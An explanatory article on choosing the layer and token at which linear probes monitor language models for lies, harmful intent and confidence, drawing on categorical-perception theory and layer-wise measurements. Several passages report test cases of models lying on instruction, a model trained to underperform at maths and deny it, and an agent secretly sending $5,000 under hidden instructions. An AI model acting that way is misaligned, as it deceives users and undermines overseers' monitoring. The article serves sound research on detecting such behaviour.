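# At what depth in a neural network should monitors read beliefs and intentions?

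## What a monitor reads inside a network, and why depth matters

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of steps called layers. A monitor can use these activations, with or without the text, to flag a lie, a harmful plan or an unreliable answer. The monitor's builder has to choose which layer it reads.

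Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" by answering "True" or "False". Under a neutral prompt, the model judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly. Under a prompt that told it to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly, it judged only 10% correctly. So under the second prompt it typically answers "False" to a statement like the one about Tokyo, even though it can judge such statements correctly. A monitor meant to catch these wrong answers could read activations from any of the 32 layers, but some layers are more useful than others. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained detectors of deceptive arguments on Llama and Qwen models and found that accuracy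 was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end.

### Layer and token position

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector for each token, the embedding. Each layer then reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After layer ℓ the vector for a token is

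h_ℓ = e + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

where e is the embedding and u_k is whatever layer k added. This running total is the residual stream. "Reading layer 16" of a 32-layer model means taking the total at 50% depth.

Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a small network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. The vector for "Japan" therefore starts with nothing about Tokyo. It can reflect the pairing of city and country only after an attention layer has copied in information about the city, which is one reason to expect little from reading at very shallow layers.

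The deepest layer is not necessarily the best one to read, because something that stood out at layer 14 may be faint by layer 30, or overlaid by other material. What a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, but Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by reading it and writing out its negative. Space in the stream is also limited, since all the layers share it and a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

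The second choice is which token to read. In these models the vector at a given token depends only on the text up to and including that token, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. A 200-token exchange in a 32-layer model therefore has 6,400 vectors, one for each token at each layer. Long and colleagues read the last token before the model's verdict, after the instruction and the statement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows scores token by token at a single layer. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues often let the model finish, append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" with a ready-made "Yes.", and read there. Two results "at layer 16" may not be comparable if one was read before the answer and the other after it.

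### The linear probe and its scores

The usual instrument is the linear probe, a classifier of the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and token, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is an offset. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and the offset, and maps the total to a number p between 0 and 1. Since p exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·h + b is positive, the probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary perpendicular to w. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, counting the offset.

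To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples (y = 1 for a lie, say, and y = 0 for an honest answer), store the activations, and adjust w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. The language model does not change. On balanced data, an untrained probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Long and colleagues fitted a new probe for each layer and each instruction on 5,000 balanced examples and tested it on 5,000 others, with whole topics held out so that memorising words would not help. A curve of accuracy against depth therefore compares 32 separate probes, rather than one fixed probe applied at different layers.

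Accuracy depends on the alarm threshold and on how common lies are, so most studies report other measures. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers above lies. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator needs. It is the share of lies that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set so that, for instance, 1% of honest answers also trigger one.

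Two probes can have the same AUROC but very different recall at a low false-positive rate. Suppose one probe scores 90% of lies above every honest answer and the remaining 10% of lies below every honest answer, while a second scores every lie above 90% of honest answers and below the other 10% of honest answers. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a 1% false-positive rate the first catches 90% of lies and the second catches none. If lies are rare in deployment, only the first probe is of much use.

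### Belief, intention and confidence

A probe learns whatever its labels mark, so the words "belief", "intention" and "confidence" need definitions that someone can apply to a transcript.

For belief, Hollinsworth and colleagues propose three criteria, any one of which is enough:

1. *Clear evidence in the context.* The conversation itself establishes the fact, for example through the output of a tool.
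2. *Neutral elicitation.* The context contains some pressure to deny the fact, and when the researchers remove that pressure with the smallest possible edit, the model affirms the fact with high probability.
3. *Belief instilled by training.* The model does well on training data that it could not do well on without having absorbed the fact. This covers common knowledge as well as beliefs that researchers plant on purpose.

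A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model believes, in this sense, to be false. The definition excludes misleading truths and does not require a wish to deceive. A knowing falsehood can also be true, if the model is mistaken. The Tokyo answer meets the second criterion, where the pressure is the instruction to be dishonest.

That criterion does not always separate pressure from evidence. In one example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, a Qwen model answered C to a question about the Palaeolithic ten times out of ten, but argued for D when told that the answer key said D. An answer key is both pressure and evidence, and a person might sincerely change their mind on seeing one. The model's written reasoning described C as a very strong candidate before settling on going along with D, which looks more like compliance than persuasion. Without such reasoning, the label depends on a judgement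 about whether the hint supplied pressure or evidence.

"Intention" can mean the user's intent or the model's own plan. A user's harmful intent is a property of the request, and its labels come from people or classifiers that judge what the user is after. The model's plan concerns what the model is going to do, and its labels come from the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a request for a poison recipe and refuses it has processed a harmful intent without having a harmful plan. A model can also have a harmful plan when the user's intent is innocent. In a test scenario that Hollinsworth and colleagues use, a user asks an agent to repay friends after a holiday, while hidden instructions tell the agent to secretly send $5,000 to a stranger's account. A second model labels each step by whether it carries out or visibly prepares the hidden transfer. Every step before the plan becomes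 visible is therefore labelled innocent, although the agent has had its instructions from the start.

Confidence can likewise refer to different quantities. A probe can be trained to predict the probability that an answer is correct, with labels that come from marking the answers. If the probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. A probe can also be trained to predict the confidence that the model states, such as "I am 90% sure", with labels taken from the model's own words. If a model writes "90%" on answers that are right 60% of the time, a probe that tracks one of these quantities will misreport the other. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a third measure, the gap between the raw scores the model gives to two candidate answers. This gap shows how strongly the model prefers one answer, and it can be wide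 even when that answer is wrong.

### What speech perception suggests about depth

All of these targets involve sorting into categories, such as true or false, harmful or harmless, and sure or unsure. Psychologists have studied for decades how sorting affects perception. Their standard example is the syllables /ba/ and /da/, which differ mainly in how one band of sound energy, the second formant, moves at the start. An experimenter can therefore build a series that goes from one to the other in equal physical steps. Haskins Laboratories' *"bdg" Continuum* is a set of 13 such syllables, from "bae" through "dae" to "gae", that differ only in that movement.

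In the identification task, listeners name each of these sounds. Their answers switch from "ba" to "da" within a narrow stretch of the series, which gives a steep S-shaped curve. *Discrimination of speech and non-speech sounds following theta-burst stimulation* put the average switch for 23 listeners about 43% of the way to "da". In the discrimination task, listeners hear two neighbouring sounds, A and B, then a third, and say which of the two it repeats. They do best when A and B lie on either side of the switch and worse when both lie well inside one category, even though the physical difference is the same. Alvin Liberman and colleagues reported this effect, called categorical perception, in 1957.

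Part of the discrimination peak can arise without any change in perception. If listeners only remembered the names they gave the sounds, and guessed when the names matched, they would be correct ½[1 + (p_A − p_B)²] of the time, where p_A and p_B are the chances of calling each sound "da". That is 82% for a pair at 10% and 90%, but barely more than half for a pair at 1% and 5%. Cacioli therefore lists three signs of the full effect: a steep identification curve, a discrimination peak higher than the names alone would predict, and a stretched distance between items on opposite sides of the boundary.

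Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, looked for the same pattern in artificial networks that classify images. They found that activations spread out near category boundaries and bunched together inside categories, more strongly in deeper layers. They use a quantity called Fisher information to derive this pattern from the requirements of an efficient code for categories. For monitors, this raises the question of whether reading a deeper layer separates categories more clearly but loses detail. A late reading might separate lies from honest answers by a wide margin but not distinguish a half-truth from an outright invention, or a firm belief from a weak one.

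There are two reasons to treat the idea as tentative. First, a language model is trained to predict text and isn't rewarded for sorting its own statements into lies and truths, so it need not compress its representations along that line. Second, McMurray (2022) argues in *The myth of categorical perception* that fifty years of experiments have ruled out the strong form of the effect in speech, and that listeners keep fine acoustic detail. The results depend heavily on the test, and the three-sound task puts a load on memory. *Grouping in object recognition* describes an easier task, with a single sound to judge on each trial, in which listeners hear far smaller differences in voice timing and their sensitivity is unrelated to the category boundary. The harder task failed to reveal detail that listeners had kept, and a weak probe can likewise miss information that a network holds.

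### Three reasons why a probe fails

When a probe does badly at some layer, the information is rarely absent there in a strict sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last token, and that the full set of token vectors at any layer also identifies the prompt. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. The exceptions are deliberately constructed cases, such as two tokens with identical embeddings, and operations like quantization, which rounds the numbers. But the theorem guarantees only that the vectors differ, not that the difference is large enough for a probe to find or that the model has already computed whether the statement in the prompt is true.

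Information can still be missing because the probe reads a token that comes before the relevant text, or because the model never formed the belief in question. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect the latter happened in a model trained to do badly at mathematics and to deny it. Their probe detected the denials with an AUROC of only 0.63, but reached 0.93 once the context included an example of the behaviour. However, the model had stated the goal in its written reasoning, which the researchers removed before running the probe, so they may have removed the belief with it.

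A second possibility is that the information is present but not linearly decodable. A lie, for example, is a mismatch between what the model takes to be true and what it says. Suppose a layer stores the truth of the statement as +1 or −1 along one direction and the coming answer as +1 or −1 along another. Honest answers are the combinations (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and lies are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). No weighted sum of the two numbers can separate honest answers from lies, and if all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The probe stays at chance until a later layer computes the mismatch and writes it along a separate direction.

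Training a more flexible probe on the same vectors can test this. Hollinsworth and colleagues did so on a large Qwen model, using the same six layers and the same token, and the average AUROC rose from 0.925 for linear probes to 0.956 for small neural networks. Some of that gap may come from training, because the linear probes were still improving at the highest learning rate tried. A flexible probe can also compute the mismatch itself, so its success shows that the vectors contain the necessary information but doesn't show whether the model ever combines it.

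Finally, the probe may have learned a different property that happened to match the labels in training. The Tokyo experiment could have this problem, because Long and colleagues labelled each example with the answer the model had been told to give. That answer is the truth under the honest instruction and its exact opposite under the dishonest one. Within either condition, a probe that reads the truth performs as well as one that reads the coming answer, since the two differ at most by a reversed sign. High accuracy at layer 14 therefore cannot show which of the two the layer holds.

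Training a probe on honest answers and testing it on dishonest ones would show whether it reads the truth or the coming answer. If it reads the truth, its AUROC against the truth stays near 1, and if it reads the coming answer, the AUROC drops towards 0. Matched pairs can leave a similar ambiguity. In a pair of transcripts from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, only the persona in the system prompt differs. This rules out differences in wording, but the probe could still respond to the persona instead of the deception. Moving the probe to another layer would not fix this, because the same labels would allow the same confusion there.

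## Why learning categories sharpens boundaries and discards detail

The idea that reading a deeper layer gives a clearer verdict but less detail is based on a mathematical argument about classifiers. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) starts from the ordinary training loss and shows that an efficient multilayer classifier should respond most strongly to small changes in its input near the border between two categories, and least strongly deep inside a category.

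### From the training loss to a coding cost

Call the input s, its category y, and the activations of the last layer before the output r. From r the network computes a probability g(y|r) for each category. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log g(y|r) for the correct category. With two categories this is the same loss that researchers use to train a probe. Averaged over all possible inputs, it splits into three parts:

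average loss = H(Y|S) + [I(Y;S) − I(Y;R)] + D

- H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the category that remains after seeing the whole input. It comes from ambiguous inputs, and no training can lower it.
- I(Y;S), a mutual information, is the amount by which seeing the input reduces uncertainty about the category. I(Y;R) is the same quantity for the activations. The difference between them is the coding cost, the category information that the layers lose on the way.
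- D is the decoding cost, the average mismatch between the probabilities that the network outputs and the ones that an ideal reader would infer from r.

The data fix I(Y;S), so lowering the coding cost means raising I(Y;R). With two equally common categories, I(Y;R) cannot exceed ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or one bit. The activations may contain much more information about the input, such as its topic or wording, but this information lowers the loss only if it helps predict the category.

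To find out where a layer should be most sensitive, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal need further assumptions. They suppose that the features relevant to the category vary along a few dimensions (take just one, x) and that a wide layer encodes x with many slightly noisy units. Then

I(Y;R) ≈ I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

where p(x) is the density of inputs at x. I(Y;X) is what exact knowledge of x would reveal about the category. The integral, with its factor of ½, is the part of the coding cost that comes from noise. In their 2021 paper Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe the fraction in words as categorization uncertainty divided by neural sensitivity.

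F_cat and F_code are both Fisher informations. The first measures how quickly the category probabilities change as x changes:

F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

Far inside a category, a small step in x hardly alters the probabilities and F_cat is close to zero. F_code measures how strongly the distribution of activations changes with x. It limits what anyone can read from the layer, since no unbiased estimate of x can have a variance below 1/F_code(x). It also determines how well an ideal observer can tell x from a neighbouring value x + δx:

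d′ = |δx| √F_code(x)

Here d′, the usual measure of discriminability in psychophysics, is the distance between the average responses to two stimuli divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

The cost is low when F_code is large wherever F_cat is large. If a layer could be extremely sensitive everywhere, the cost would vanish without any compression. Compression therefore follows only if sensitivity is limited, and how strong it is depends on how sensitivity is limited. For a limit on the average of F_code^α, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the best choice is F_code ∝ F_cat^(1/(1+α)). With α = 1, neural sensitivity grows only as the square root of category sensitivity.

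Strict proportionality comes out of a related theory, the information bottleneck of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, which makes compression an explicit goal. It minimises I(S;R) − βI(Y;R), so the network pays for every bit that it keeps about the input and gets β times as much back for every bit about the category. The ordinary training loss has no such charge, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that it corresponds to the limit of very large β. In a wide layer, the information about x grows as the average of ½ ln F_code. At each x the trade-off is then to minimise

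½ ln F_code + (β/2) F_cat / F_code

and setting the derivative to zero gives F_code = βF_cat. Whether real networks compress in the bottleneck's sense is disputed. Other researchers found that some of the numerical evidence from Tishby and his collaborators depended on which activation function the network used.

### An example with two Gaussian categories

Let x stand for how harmful a request is. Harmless and harmful requests are equally common and follow Gaussian distributions centred on −0.5 and +0.5, each with variance 0.25. The log odds that a request at x is harmful are

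[(x + 0.5)² − (x − 0.5)²] / (2 × 0.25) = 4x

so the probability is P = sigmoid(4x), and the boundary lies at x = 0. The slope of this curve is 4P(1 − P). Putting it into the formula for F_cat gives

F_cat = [4P(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = 16P(1 − P)

The last two columns of the table give d′ for a small fixed step in x, relative to its value at the boundary, under two of the possible limits on sensitivity.

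| x | P(harmful) | F_cat | Relative d′ if F_code ∝ F_cat | Relative d′ if F_code ∝ √F_cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

If F_code matches F_cat, requests near x = 1 are about 3.8 times harder to tell apart than requests at the boundary. Under the weaker match, they are 1.9 times harder.

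These ratios don't determine whether the detail is readable in absolute terms. Suppose F_code is 100 times F_cat and a monitor has to rank two requests that differ by 0.1. Then d′ is 2.0 at the boundary and 0.53 near x = 1. With Gaussian noise, these give AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.65. But F_code normally grows in proportion to the number of units in the layer. In a layer 16 times as wide, both values of d′ would be four times as large, and the AUROC near x = 1 would rise to 0.93. The monitor could then rank the requests there fairly well, even though the compression is just as strong.

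The peak of F_cat falls exactly on the boundary in this example because the two categories have the same variance. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that the peak generally lies near the boundary but not on it, and that for Gaussian categories it shifts towards the category with the larger spread. With centres at −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, their formulas give a boundary at −0.09 and a peak at about 0.01. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak is at 0.81, most of the way to the centre of the broader category. If harmful requests are more varied than harmless ones, the finest resolution should therefore lie somewhat on the harmful side.

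### The degree and the kind of harm

Detail beyond x = 1, where the verdict is already 98% certain, is of little use to an operator who only wants to block harmful requests, but an operator who wants to send the very worst requests to human reviewers needs it. Little of that detail is left when F_code equals F_cat. Adding up the small steps of d′ along the scale then gives a length of 1.30 from 0 to 1, 0.23 from 1 to 2, and 0.04 for everything beyond 2.

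The score behind the verdict may still be informative. The log odds are 4x, so in a network without noise they would rank requests perfectly by severity. This works because x determines both how severe a request is and how clearly it is harmful in the example, but the two can differ in real requests. A score that measures certainty would rank a request for help stealing a bicycle, which is clearly harmful but fairly mild, above a question about growing a pathogen, which may come from a student or from someone planning an attack.

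With several dimensions, F_cat becomes a matrix. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that for M categories it has at most M − 1 directions of nonzero sensitivity at any point, so a classifier with two categories has only one. Moving along any other direction leaves the category probabilities unchanged to first order, so representing that direction finely doesn't reduce the coding cost. The difference between a poison recipe and a phishing email could lie entirely along such a direction. Training on five levels of severity would give up to four useful directions and put boundaries between the levels, where resolution should be best.

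A small simulation shows how a network can lose such differences. In *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018) created inputs with 10 to 100 binary features, some of which matched the category while the rest were random. They trained a network first to reconstruct its inputs and then to name the category, until it was right at least 99% of the time. After each stage, they measured the distances between inputs in the network's hidden layer. Learning the categories put more weight on the features that matched and less on the random ones. As a result, inputs from different categories moved apart and those from the same category moved closer together.

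Separation and compression both generally grew as fewer features matched the category. When most features matched, learning to reconstruct the inputs had already separated the categories, so learning their names changed little. When very few matched, compression grew further but separation weakened, because the whole space occupied by the inputs had shrunk. The network lost information that didn't help predict the label, so the choice of training labels determines what a compressed layer keeps. The results also suggest that training on a category need not distort a representation in which that category already stands out.

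### What it means for a layer to discard information

In the strict sense of information theory, a network can only lose information with depth. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so the data-processing inequality applies:

I(Y;R_L) ≤ … ≤ I(Y;R_2) ≤ I(Y;R_1) ≤ I(Y;S)

The same holds for information about the input itself. By this measure, no layer would be better to read than the first. That conflicts with the chance-level accuracy Boxo and colleagues found in early layers.

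Part of the explanation is that the inequality covers whole layers, while a monitor often reads a single token. Suppose four statements pair each of Tokyo and Paris with each of Japan and France. Each country appears in one true statement and one false one, so the vector at its token starts with zero bits about whether the statement is true. Attention can raise that to one bit by copying in information about the city, but the layer as a whole gains nothing because it had the full bit from the start.

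How much can be recovered from a layer also depends on the method used to read it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts give different vectors, and they also recovered the prompts. Their algorithm takes the vectors of all tokens at one layer and works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until the model reproduces the target vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. They conclude that missing information is never why a probe fails. That is fair for the text of the prompt, but the algorithm can run a copy of the model repeatedly, whereas a linear probe computes one weighted sum. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* also finds that the difficulty is computing the answer efficiently, since the answer is unique.

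The vectors of different prompts also do not converge as they pass through the layers. Nikolaou and colleagues compared prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the smallest distance between any two last-token vectors was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. This increase is weaker evidence of preserved detail than it seems, because the residual stream is a running sum. Whole vectors can grow with depth, and the distances between them may grow too without any distinction becoming easier to read.

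Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that takes the reader into account. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and define the usable information that X provides about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with X. The usable information is the first minus the second. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes and the two labels are equally common, it is 0.69 nats (one bit) minus the loss of the best probe. A best loss of 0.20 therefore means 0.49 nats of usable information, or 71% of the maximum.

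Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. For someone with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as its plain text. A reader with limited computing power can predict the plans only from the plain text, so decrypting the message creates usable information for that reader.

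A layer can likewise make information usable to a linear probe without adding any. In the earlier example, a layer stores a statement's truth and the coming answer as +1 or −1 along separate directions. The usable information about lying is zero for linear probes and the full 0.69 for probes that can multiply the two numbers. Once a later layer writes out the product, linear probes also get 0.69, although the mutual information hasn't changed. Later layers can also make information less usable by overlaying or spreading out something that a linear probe could read before.

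Linear probe accuracy tracks usable information, so it can rise and fall with depth without contradicting the data-processing inequality. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons between networks. It separates what a representation encodes from how it encodes it, and the choice of predictors determines which differences in encoding count. A richer family of predictors isn't always better for a monitor, because it can fit noise when there are few labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that loosens as the family gets more complex and, for typical families, tightens with the square root of the number of examples.

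Compression within a category is best understood as a drop in relative distance. Two harmful requests can move closer together compared with everything else that varies in the activations, such as topic and style. For a probe trained on a limited number of examples, that variation acts much like noise. The first term of the bottleneck, I(S;R), never falls in a network that computes without random noise and maps every prompt to its own set of vectors, because every layer keeps all the information about the prompt.

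### From classifiers to next-token predictors

A language model only partly satisfies the theory's assumptions. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume slightly noisy units, overlapping categories, and training on the full distribution of data instead of a finite sample. They expect their conclusions to hold more widely, and their simulations with handwritten digits agree with the theory. But a language model usually runs without added noise, and a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is clearly true rather than borderline.

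A bigger difference is in the categories. A language model's training also minimises cross-entropy, but its categories are the possible next tokens, about 128,000 of them for Llama-3.1-8B. For such a model, the theory predicts sharp boundaries between contexts that call for different next tokens. It predicts sharp boundaries for lies or harmful requests only if they change the next token.

In the Tokyo experiment, the model answers "False" to the statement that Tokyo is in Japan when it is under the dishonest instruction. Under the neutral instruction, it should answer "False" to the statement that Tokyo is in France. The first answer is a lie and the second is honest, but both are the same token. The training loss pushes the final layers to separate "False" from "True", but not to separate the lie from the honest answer at that token. If anything, the theory predicts that the two kinds of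 "False" will move closer together towards the output.

Predicting text well requires some distinctions that the next token doesn't reveal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied small transformers trained on sequences from processes with hidden states. They use "belief state" to mean the best estimate of the current hidden state given the tokens so far, expressed as a probability distribution over the possible states. The term doesn't refer to whether a model believes a statement.

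One of their processes repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. After seeing only "01", an observer knows that the random token comes next. After seeing only "10", the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, and both are equally likely. In both cases, then, the next token has an even chance of being 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A model that merged the two cases completely would make avoidable mistakes later.

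However, the architecture allows this information to disappear before the output. The last layer's vector at a token is used only to predict the next token, while attention at later positions uses the outputs of earlier layers. A distinction that matters only for predictions further ahead must therefore be available in some earlier layer, but it doesn't have to reach the last one.

Shai and colleagues observed this in a process with 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token forecast. A linear map recovered the belief states poorly from any single layer, including the final one, but well from the combined activations of all layers. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in the next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). In another process, where different belief states imply different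 next-token forecasts, the belief states remained readable up to the final layer.

These were toy models, with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. Good prediction doesn't guarantee a linear code, since a hand-built transformer solves the 36-state task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Still, Shai and colleagues point to an earlier study of ordinary language models in which forecasts of tokens further ahead were most accurate from intermediate layers. The fact that a model has lied may well help to predict much later text even when it makes no difference to the next token, because the model often has to stay consistent with the lie for the rest of the conversation. Such a model could represent the lie clearly in its middle layers and only faintly in its final layer.

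## Measurements of category structure from layer to layer

The predicted geometry is easiest to look for in image classifiers, because their last layer outputs the category. Language models have no such layer for most categories relevant to monitoring, and researchers have found that category structure changes differently with depth in these models.

### Image classifiers

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal began with handwritten digits. They needed a series of images that gradually turns a 4 into a 9. Mixing the pixels of the two digits would only have superimposed them, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They moved in small steps from the compressed version of a 4 to that of a 9 and reconstructed an image at each step. Every image in the series looks like a plausible digit.

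They showed the series to a classifier with two hidden layers and compared the activations f(x₁) and f(x₂) for each pair of neighbouring images:

D(x₁, x₂) = 1 − f(x₁)·f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ ‖f(x₂)‖)

This quantity, the cosine distance, is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. It ignores the vectors' lengths, which makes layers of different sizes easier to compare. Before training, the distance was roughly the same all along the series. After training, it peaked where the classifier switched from "4" to "9", and the deeper of the two layers was more categorical. Averages over 1,650 such series in a network with three hidden layers showed the same pattern. In every layer, distances were larger around the switch than elsewhere, and this effect was strongest in the deepest layer.

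In a second experiment, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a convolutional network, which scans images with small filters, on photographs of cats and dogs. They then showed it a loop of 28 generated images that morphs from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog and back to the first dog. In the first layers, the distances between neighbouring images followed visible changes in the picture, and the largest jump came where a tongue stuck out of the animal's mouth. In the last hidden layer, the tongue made no difference, and only neighbours on opposite sides of the line between cat and dog could be told apart. In the last convolutional layers, just before it, the distances had a clear peak at that line, but images of the same species could still be told apart. A monitor that had to report both the species and the tongue would do better at an earlier layer than at the last hidden one.

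A categoricality index compares whole layers without requiring a series of images. For each layer, it uses the distances between pairs of images from the same category and the distances between pairs from different categories. The index is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these two sets of distances, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 90% of same-category pairs but only 20% of different-category pairs lie closer than some distance, the index is at least 0.7. The index is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

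In VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the index barely exceeded the untrained level in the first layers, then rose with depth and was highest in the last two hidden layers. It stayed flat in an untrained copy, so the rise depends on training. Some of the final increase may be due to the type of layer, because the last layers of VGG16 are fully connected, and in the digit experiments fully connected layers were more categorical than convolutional ones even at shallow depth. A transformer repeats one kind of layer throughout, so it has no such change near the output.

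### Numbers in language models

Cacioli ran a comparable test, using numerals, on six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The step from 9 to 10 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9, but it adds a digit. If a model treats one-digit and two-digit numbers as separate categories, its activations for 9 and 10 should lie further apart than the values alone imply.

Cacioli put each whole number from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged a model's activations for each number over four sentences. The 17 numbers form 136 pairs, and at every layer each pair has a cosine distance. Representational similarity analysis compares such a table of measured distances with a table that a hypothesis predicts. The two main hypotheses were

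- distance only: d = |log x_i − log x_j|
- distance plus boundary: d = |log x_i − log x_j| + λb

where b is 1 if the two numbers have different digit counts and 0 otherwise. Cacioli fixed λ at 1 instead of fitting it to the data, so the second formula had no extra freedom. The logarithms reflect an earlier finding that language models space numbers roughly by ratio.

With natural logarithms, the first formula gives a distance of 0.11 between 9 and 10, and 0.81 between 4 and 9. The second formula raises the distance between 9 and 10 to 1.11 and leaves the other unchanged, so it predicts that 9 is closer to 4 than to 10. It places every pair that crosses the boundary further apart than any pair that does not.

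Cacioli scored each formula by its rank correlation with the measured distances, which depends only on the order of the values. Each gain in the table is how much the boundary term raised this correlation, averaged over what Cacioli calls the primary layers, a band of 15 to 23 middle layers in each model. A negative gain means that the formula without the boundary term fit better.

| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Extra variance explained | Gain at hot/cold | Names the digit-count category |
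|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.023 | +0.319 | 5.0% | −0.062 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.060 | +0.268 | 14.5% | −0.038 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | +0.063 | +0.279 | 17.4% | −0.027 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.035 | +0.162 | 7.9% | −0.009 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | +0.087 | +0.476 | 26.7% | −0.039 | No |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | +0.032 | +0.305 | 6.7% | −0.069 | Not testable |

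At both 10 and 100, the formula with the boundary term fit better at every primary layer of every model. In a separate regression, Cacioli predicted the measured distances from log-distance and then added an indicator for crossing the boundary, which explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance.

The gains at 100 are much larger than those at 10, but the jump itself is not necessarily larger. The numbers from 4 to 20 span 1.61 units on the log scale, while the set around 100, from 70 to 130, spans only 0.62. A boundary of the same size therefore accounts for more of the differences at 100. The distance-only formula also left little to explain at 10, where its best correlation across layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.92, compared with 0.44 at 100.

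The distance between activations for neighbouring numbers is a more direct measure. The distance from 9 to 10 was between 1.42 times (Phi) and 2.29 times (Mistral) the average step elsewhere in the series. Logarithmic spacing alone would give a ratio of about 1.05. Around 15, where the digit count does not change, the measured ratios were between 0.92 and 1.07.

These results show added distance between categories, but they do not show compression, in which items within a category move closer together. The boundary formula would fit perfectly if a model kept the original distances within each category and moved the two-digit numbers away from the one-digit numbers as a block. Cacioli also tested a formula that multiplies distances across the boundary instead of adding a constant to them. Adding a constant fit better at most primary layers in five of the six models, while results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct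 were split. A constant shift would not hurt a monitor, since it would make the category easier to read and leave 4 and 9 as far apart as before. Showing compression would require a baseline for the distances within a category, such as the untrained networks that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used.

### Whether the effect extends beyond number format

A boundary term might improve the fit anywhere in the series if the distances were uneven for some other reason. Cacioli therefore tested a false boundary at 15, and the term worsened the fit in all six models. A false boundary at 150 improved the fit slightly, by 0.012 to 0.042. Cacioli suspects that the boundary at 100 affects this result, although the numbers in this set run from 130 to 170, so no pair crosses 100.

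Whatever their cause, these gains are a reason to be cautious about the smallest effects at 10. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained only 0.023 at 10, and it gained 0.017 at 150, where nothing changes. The gains at 100 are far too large to dismiss for this reason.

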